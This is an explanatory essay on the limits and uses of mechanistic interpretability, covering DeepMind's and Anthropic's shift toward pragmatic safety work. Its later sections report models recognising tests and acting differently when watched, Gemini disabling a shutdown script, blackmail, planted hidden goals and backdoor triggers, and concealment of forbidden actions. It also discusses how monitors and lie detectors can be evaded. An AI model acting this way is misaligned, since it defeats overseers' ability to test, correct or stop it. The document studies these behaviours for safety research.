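Nearly all large files have no short description, because there are far more large files than short descriptions. There are fewer than 2ⁿ descriptions shorter than n bits, so descriptions of under a kilobyte (8,000 bits) can pick out fewer than 2^8,000 of the 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible one-terabyte files. A trained network is not a random file, so this argument doesn't rule out a short description of a real model, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a complete explanation to fit on a page.

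In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott apply a similar argument to current models. They think an explanation of under a kilobyte is unlikely to capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If one could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

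They also argue that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly interacting parts produce behaviour that no part shows alone. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either; a driver may not know why he took one parking space instead of the next.

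These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will write a short, complete account of a large language model. But a single question about the model can still have a short answer. The circuit that chooses a closing quotation mark in OpenAI's weight-sparse model is tiny, however much else the model has learned. A short explanation of that choice would let someone simplify only that circuit, so it doesn't imply that the whole model is needlessly large.

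Some questions do depend on the whole network. To show that a model will never insert a vulnerability into code, a researcher has to rule out every route to that behaviour, including rare ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an explanation that keeps only the main patterns loses the edge cases, and the danger often lies in those cases. For example, the hand-built curve detectors left out the trained detectors' tolerance for colour and texture.

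### An explanation as long as an operating system

According to evhub, Olah expects that the code recovered from a whole network might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but that it would still be understandable and faithful to the network. He reasons that networks seem to learn meaningful features, so people could go through all of them with enough effort.

Lillicrap and Kording say that, at least so far, an explanation has had to be compact to count as meaningful understanding. Programmers have a looser standard. They can fix a fault in a large program without understanding all of it, because they can find the relevant part and work out what it does. By that standard, the size of the explanation makes interpreting a neural network laborious, but not impossible.

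One weakness of the comparison is that people divided the Linux kernel into parts so that others could work on it, and nothing in gradient descent requires a network to be divided this way. If every part of a network depended on every other part, someone might have to read all of the decompiled code to answer one question. So the code's structure matters at least as much as its length. The evidence on whether networks have separable parts is mixed. Ablating a small circuit can destroy one skill, but language models also store features in overlapping directions and partly compensate for missing components.

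Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the right language for describing networks should let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it. The rebuilt curve circuit passes this demanding test for less than 1% of InceptionV1. Lillicrap and Kording admit that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and say that researchers who think this is impossible might look for a proof.

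### Do you have to run the network to find out?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on an online forum, makes a related argument from *computational irreducibility*. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state faster than the system itself reaches it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment until then, but ecologists have no such shortcut for a forest. The post argues that an advanced AI acting in the world will probably be like the forest, so the most efficient way to predict its behaviour will be to run it. It also compares circuit analysis to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain, which it considers a failure.

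Even if this is right, it mainly limits detailed prediction. One commenter replied that nobody can predict AlphaZero's chess moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a test environment, and whose result affects much of what the model does. That would be important to know even if they couldn't predict the model's exact words.

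The ecologists quoted in the post also say that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when they couldn't have predicted it. Much of interpretability is this kind of explanation, since researchers want to know how a model reached an answer it has already given. Irreducibility is a bigger obstacle to guaranteeing what a model will do in new situations. The post argues mainly from neural networks' resemblance to biological systems, and doesn't prove that the networks are irreducible.

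### A bag of heuristics

Networks may also contain parts that we can understand individually but that don't form an elegant whole. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models, with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It focused mainly on Llama 3 8B, which processes each number up to 1,000 as a single token.

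The researchers began by replacing one component's activations at a time with its activations on a different sum. They found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they kept this circuit and replaced all other activations with their averages, it retained 96% of the model's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of those MLP layers were enough.

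Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active in subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. This simplified example gives one point for each of three rules, of which only the first comes from the study:

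| Possible answer to 226 − 68 | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three. If the last rule failed to activate, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and place it between memorising answers and following a general algorithm. To test it, they switched off all the neurons associated with one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. It didn't fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the model had not started with another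 method and later replaced it.

Llama got some sums wrong because the relevant neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, not because there were too few of them.

This counts against the hope of finding a neat algorithm behind every skill, but it is fairly encouraging for tractability because the researchers could catalogue the rules. They defined the types of rule by hand, then used a program to match them to neurons. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers could not clearly identify a pattern in the remaining 9%.

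The 91% figure makes the catalogue seem more exact than it is. A neuron counted as following a rule if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted. The researchers also acknowledge that they looked for rules people would recognise, and that models which read one digit at a time might work differently.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to catalogue. Each sum has two numbers, so researchers can plot a neuron's activation on a grid and see whether the pattern is a stripe or a block. No such grid exists for a neuron that helps to write a legal argument. Such a task may involve far more rules, and their effects may depend on one another.

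Whether a method counts as an algorithm or a bag of heuristics depends partly on the level of description. Like Llama, the modular addition network adds up several weak signals, but people call its method an algorithm because one formula describes all the signals and works for every pair of numbers. No one has yet found such a formula for Llama's rules, and they fail on some sums.

### Patterns that people cannot see

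A catalogue helps only if people can recognise its entries. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence that image networks rely on patterns that people can't see. They studied *adversarial examples*, which are images changed so slightly that they look the same to a person, although a network now misclassifies them.

They define a feature f as *useful* if it tends to agree with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1. It is *robust* if it still does so after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

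useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

robust: average of min_δ y·f(x + δ) > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful but stops being reliable under attack. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is brighter by 0.02 in pictures of cats and darker by 0.02 in pictures of dogs, on top of independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody could see the difference, but the sum of all the pixels averages +200 for cats and −200 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign identifies the animal correctly about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.04 toward the other animal makes the sign wrong about 98% of the time.

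To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed ordinary photographs so that a trained network assigned them to a different class, such as classifying a dog as a cat. They labelled each changed photograph with its new class, trained a new network on these photographs, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
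|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most surprising. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learns from their visible shape should call real dogs cats. A network trained on these labels could do well on normal photographs only by learning from the tiny changes.

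Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods designed to produce clear explanations may hide what the network uses. This seriously challenges the assumption that humans can understand everything important in a network.

But a pattern can be easy to describe even if people can't see it. In the example with 10,000 pixels, "the picture is very slightly brighter overall" is a complete explanation, although no one could see the difference. The experiment shows that people can't see the features, but mathematics or other tools might still make them understandable.

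Later research also disputes what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, since a generally useful feature should also help a network learn good representations of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular network instead of using non-robust features, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

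*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an explanation that would be more encouraging for interpretability. When features have overlapping directions, an attacker can slightly activate many of them so that the interference adds up. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network was fooled, and training the network to resist attacks changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, Gorton and Lewis tested only the second effect and found it too. If they are right, a network could be easy to fool even if all its features were understandable. Any such account still has to explain why a new network can learn so much about real photographs from the altered ones.

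### Biology, physics and neural networks

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the claim that interpretability is impossible by comparing the field with biology. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists have not given up, and he thinks AI researchers should be equally ambitious.

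The comparison with biology is a good answer to the argument that complex systems can't be studied through their parts, since biologists study molecules and cells as well as whole animals. It is a weaker answer to Lillicrap and Kording, who accept that researchers have complete access to networks but say this has not been enough. People also designed the training procedure, not the solution it finds. And biologists usually explain particular processes, such as how a cell copies its DNA, without expecting to explain the whole organism. Their success gives more reason to hope that researchers can answer many separate questions about a network than that they can explain all of it.

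Potts also disagrees with critics about the field's record. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent", and cite months of work on Chinchilla that produced only a partial explanation. Potts replies that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another kind of language model, and that in 2013 researchers used a new method of analysis to find an image classifier that was then the best on ImageNet. But on safety, he conceded that he had no success story as of August 2025, and noted that when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people detected and fixed this without any known use of circuit analysis. Some of the strongest results on circuits came later, including OpenAI's weight-sparse models and the decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model.

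Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which starts with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. It is closer to mechanistic interpretability than they suggest, since both look for meaningful directions in activations. The main difference is that representation engineering doesn't try to trace the steps that connect those directions.

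In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect regularities at a still more general level. They argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. They point to simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, useful results about infinitely wide or deep networks, and simple laws that predict how performance improves with size. They also cite behaviour that recurs across very different networks, and progress in understanding the settings that engineers choose before training.

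One of those settings is the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. With ordinary methods, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. The theory shows how to rescale the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find that rate on a small model and use it on a large one, without knowing what any neuron represents.

Simon and colleagues compare their theory, learning mechanics, to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory describes averages and other broad statistics, much as the temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording had warned against applying this analogy to what a brain or network has learned, because gas molecules are interchangeable while each neuron may have its own role. The two positions are compatible, because a theory could predict a model's average loss very accurately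 without showing whether the model has learned that balloons are made of rubber.

Lillicrap and Kording recommended studying how networks learn because they doubted that anyone could understand a trained network. Success in learning mechanics would therefore not refute them, but it could help interpretability indirectly. Researchers often assume that features correspond to directions, that few features are active at once, and that circuits occupy only part of a network. Simon and colleagues hope to derive from the data and the training process when these assumptions hold. They also report evidence that different large networks learn similar representations, which would let researchers reuse explanations, but the apparent similarity depends heavily on the choice of measure.

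## Is partial understanding enough?

Nobody has fully explained a large language model, and by December 2026 the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both stopped treating a full explanation as their main goal. They now focus on knowledge of a model's internals that helps with specific safety problems. Other researchers think the teams are giving up too soon, because partial knowledge is least reliable when a model is deceptive.

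### Google DeepMind changes course

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the modular addition network, runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reported that Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, at least before companies deploy human-level systems. Nanda had gone from seeing a low chance that the field would matter enormously to seeing a high chance that it would matter moderately.

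That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues set out the team's new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Superposition and self-repair still obstructed it, and there was no sign that the errors of sparse autoencoders would disappear or that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough at the largest sizes. The behaviour worth explaining had also changed, because models now reason at length and use tools over many steps, which most existing techniques handle badly. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AI will match people at most intellectual work within two to five years.

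The team still regards ambitious work as one bet among several. It thinks researchers should judge this work as they would any other method, by what it lets them do.

To measure that, the team uses *proxy tasks*, which are tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones.

| Aim for future models | Proxy task on a current model |
|---|---|
| Stop models behaving differently when tested | Suppress test awareness in a model that already shows it |
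| Identify hidden goals | Plant a goal in a model and ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| Detect deception | Catch a model lying in a natural setting, such as when someone asks whether it faked its tests |
| Control what a model learns from flawed data | Train on data in which every example contains a misleading cue, and stop the model learning the cue without changing the data |

A proxy task can also test whether a piece of understanding is right. Two researchers supervised by the team compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Perhaps the base model could already do this but did not do it at the right times. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the text while the reasoning model only signalled when to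 backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Proxy tasks can also be misleading. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test full of such statements, yet miss every model that lies without writing one.

### When simple probes won

The team changed its mind largely because of sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 trying to improve. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for any practical use.

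Proxy tasks gave clearer answers. In one, the team compared two ways of building a classifier, for example to detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, while the alternative uses a weighted sum of just a few autoencoder features. The team expected the second kind to work better on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose most harmful requests in the training data are in English and most harmless ones are in French. An ordinary probe might partly learn to detect English without anyone noticing. A classifier built from a few labelled features should be less prone to this, and a researcher could see an "English" feature in it and remove it.

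The sparse classifiers mostly did not generalise better, contrary to the prediction. One possible reason is feature absorption, which doesn't affect a probe on the raw activation. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge.

The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying false answers came across features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing those features made the model invent answers about unfamiliar subjects or decline easy questions about familiar ones. The team therefore recommends using autoencoders when researchers don't yet know what to look for, and collecting labelled examples when they do. It cut back its own autoencoder research accordingly.

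This is good evidence against autoencoders as detectors of known concepts, but weaker evidence against the ambitious programme. A probe can show that information is present in an activation without explaining how the model computed or uses that information.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where he gives his own view rather than his team's. He first compares interpretability to debugging. A programmer can print a few values from a faulty program, guess at the cause and run it again, learning a little each time. With a debugger, the programmer can stop the program and inspect everything, which often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao expects a mechanistic account to help in the same way when researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is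 right, for instance when they suspect that a model is secretly working against them.

He also expects understanding to last longer. Future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why a method works are more likely to see which changes would break it.

A commenter on the essay adds that the pragmatic approach may limit itself, because developers who train or select models using a signal from the internals also favour models that hide the signal. Developers who understood the mechanism could instead correct the cause of the problem, and might be harder to fool. Barez and colleagues similarly rate ambitious work in their survey as more robust to deception than pragmatic work, but slower to have an effect and harder to scale.

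Careful explanations can turn out to be wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In 2023 researchers proposed an algorithm to explain how these networks work. A second group argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third group found gaps in both. An engineer who had relied on the first explanation would have been confident for the wrong reasons.

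Gao's third argument is that ambitious work can measure its progress. Researchers can test feature descriptions and circuits, for example by causal scrubbing, and see how much worse the model gets. He admits that the strictest versions of these tests give every existing method "a score of precisely zero", so he favors using weaker tests for now and gradually making them stricter. A zero for every method shows how far away full understanding is, but not which method is closest. Gao also points out that researchers have an incentive to avoid stricter tests, because these make a new result look less impressive than an older one.

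Gao would next like to build on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers to make a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, the first GPT model. Gao hopes it would show how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

Another commenter doubts that the goal makes sense. If "full understanding" means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is unattainable, because models absorb a great deal of the world's detail and nobody can hold it all in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts for each question would not be enough, because a perfect answer would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, and that again requires all the detail. If a well-supported but imperfect answer will do, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

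That is a strong objection to promising certainty about a whole model. It is weaker against Gao's practical arguments, since a debugger is useful even to people who never understand the entire program. Gao and the commenter disagree more about what to promise than about what to fund. Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible, and the commenter wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they are more likely to apply to very different future systems.

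Africa (2026) summarises a more optimistic argument in *David Africa's Shortform*. Nick Cammarata, who labelled images for the curve-detector study, now thinks that networks mostly don't use superposition. In his audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main job and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds up, researchers could study neurons directly, and explaining a whole network might be much easier than most assume. The result is hard to reconcile with the one-layer transformer in which the typical neuron scored zero for interpretability, though "one main job" may be a looser standard. Africa describes the idea as a working hypothesis.

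### Finding a planted goal

Blind audits offer some of the clearest evidence of what partial knowledge can do. One team deliberately gives a model a flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In an experiment that Amodei described in 2025, the flaw was something like a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also cites extracting a hidden goal as a success for sparse autoencoders.

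None of the teams needed a complete account of the model. But Amodei's description doesn't show that they needed interpretability, since an auditor can also question a model, vary its prompts or search its training data for clues.

Whether an audit needs the training data matters because an outside auditor may not have it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, did better than those with the comparison tools and sometimes succeeded without the training data.

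The teams in these audits know that something is wrong, so they can keep looking until they find it. With an ordinary model, an auditor has to decide when to stop, and may mistake a harmless oddity for a hidden goal. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that developed gradually in training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage it overtly, but one that tried to avoid detection would be a harder test.

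### Steering against test awareness

When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of such behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened this awareness by steering, the rate on the same tests rose to roughly 8%.

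The best method was remarkably simple. It used only two contrasting prompts, one of which brings the idea of a test to mind more than the other. The difference between their activations gives a direction, which researchers subtract as the model runs:

v = h(test) − h(ordinary use)

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength. If activations had only two entries, and the prompts gave (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v would be (2, 0). With α = 1, steering would change a later activation of (3, 4) to (1, 4) and leave the second entry alone. In a real model, the direction also includes anything else that differs between the prompts, such as their tone.

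Sparse autoencoders did not outperform this vector, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions. So the example supports using a model's internals, but not the idea that doing so requires an elaborate decomposition.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower than 8%. It could be higher because steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, and lower because steering may itself cause bad behaviour. Unlike Lindsey's preferred vector, several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail anyone. A model that no longer talks about being tested may still be aware of it, so its silence doesn't show that the steering has worked.

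The project also doesn't fully fit the DeepMind recipe. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. They had no proxy task, and setting one would have been risky, because a researcher rewarded for finding more misbehaviour could choose the vector that produces the most. Nanda and his co-authors accept that open exploration worked here, and attribute this partly to good judgement and partly to Anthropic's early access to new models, which still have a lot left to discover.

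### Thoughts that a model doesn't write down

Many questions can be answered without access to a model's internals. DeepMind's team looked into reports that models sometimes resist being shut down. In the experiment, a model solves maths problems one at a time and learns that the machine will shut down before the model finishes. It can prevent this by disabling a script. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

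The researchers began by reading Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They stopped there without needing more elaborate techniques, which Nanda told Wiblin was slightly embarrassing.

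However, a written chain of thought does not always faithfully record how a model reached its answer. Nanda described models whose answer to whether magnesium or aluminium has the larger atomic number depended on the order of the two names. Their written reasoning justified whichever answer they gave and never mentioned the order. The shutdown result is convincing mainly because changing the prompt changed the behaviour.

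The difference between written and unwritten thoughts also matters in tests before release. DeepMind found some test awareness in Gemini 3 Pro by reading transcripts from its training. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders during the audit and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods, which matters because the autoencoder's descriptions can include invented details. Reading the transcripts could not have revealed a belief that Claude never expressed. A simple probe for test awareness might have revealed it, but only if the auditors had thought to look for it.

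### Removing knowledge

Partial understanding is riskier when researchers use it to change a model permanently. ROME, a method from 2022, finds the MLP layer that seems to store a fact and edits its weights. After an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, a model asked how to get to the tower gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have cleanly replaced one fact with another.

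Nanda thinks the edit was more like shouting over the old fact than erasing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". He thinks most attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge also suppress it without deleting it. Anyone with the weights can undo the suppression fairly easily, so this is not a safe way to prepare a model for public release.

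Later methods are more precise. Barez and colleagues describe one called PISCES, which uses autoencoder features to find and edit the weights associated with a concept. It reduces the model's accuracy on that concept almost to chance while mostly preserving other abilities. Barez and colleagues warn that such methods may still leave some of the knowledge accessible through certain prompts.

Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving the knowledge out of the training data. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data had been filtered to remove material on biological threats. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. Filtering requires no knowledge of a model's internals, but it is expensive and doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. A filtered model could also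 look up the missing facts online.

### Can researchers detect lies without understanding everything else?

Some researchers argue that a lie detector doesn't require a complete account of a model. It could provide some evidence about whether the model is lying even if nobody knew how the model decides whether the next word is "is" or "was". Sceptics question how much evidence it would provide. Lying depends on what a model believes, what it intends and how it turns both into words, and these may be hard to separate from the mechanisms it uses for ordinary prediction. If networks have no simple parts that researchers can study separately, a signal for lying may be very unreliable.

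Experiments support the first view in at least one case. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the models in which the year in the prompt triggered hidden behaviour. Researchers could detect that behaviour from the models' activations without explaining how the models chose their words. But other researchers had planted that behaviour. To detect lies that nobody planted, researchers first need examples where they have good reason to think the model knew the truth, and these are hard to find.

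Even a good detector can be of limited use by itself. Suppose 100 answers in a million are lies, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers. It will flag 95 lies and about 10,000 honest answers. This would greatly help a team that can investigate 10,000 cases, but any particular flagged answer has only about a 1% chance of being a lie. The detector would also miss five lies, which could be the ones that matter most.

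Nanda proposes combining several imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. If reading a model's answers, reading its chain of thought and monitoring its activations each miss 20% of problems, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of problems will get past all three. If a model that hides something in its answers always hides it in its chain of thought too, 4% will. A detector that reads activations is valuable even if it is no more accurate than the other methods, as long as it fails on different cases.

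None of this can prove that a model never lies, so Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors say exactly what they searched. "No deception circuit was found among the strongest 10% of connections" is a much weaker claim than "there is no deception circuit".

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In 2025 Amodei set a goal for Anthropic: by 2027, "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems." He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, like a medical scan. The 2027 goal requires methods that rarely miss a serious problem, but not a complete explanation of a model.

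Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term programme of breaking models into interpretable components. The team now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more general studies of how models think.

One reason is that models are becoming harder to monitor from outside. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but it may not be for later models. Lindsey's team therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that read activations.

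Another reason is that models have misbehaved outside artificial demonstrations. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. His team has worked hard to find out what the models were "thinking" in such cases. This is a serious practical use of interpretability, but it starts after someone has noticed a problem, whereas Amodei wanted to detect most problems in the first place.

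The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues gives little reason to think the field is close to that. They found that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is "largely untested". Steering vectors often work less well on inputs unlike those used to make them, and a monitor that has stopped tracking a concept gives no warning. Prompting often controls behaviour better than methods that change the internals. Compute is another obstacle, since training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours.

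Barez and colleagues still expect mechanistic analysis to be indispensable in the near term, because it can find failures that behavioural tests miss. They recommend it as one safeguard among several, and Nanda takes the same view. On this evidence, Anthropic is unlikely to reach Amodei's goal in 2027. His longer-term prediction can't be judged until the 2030s.
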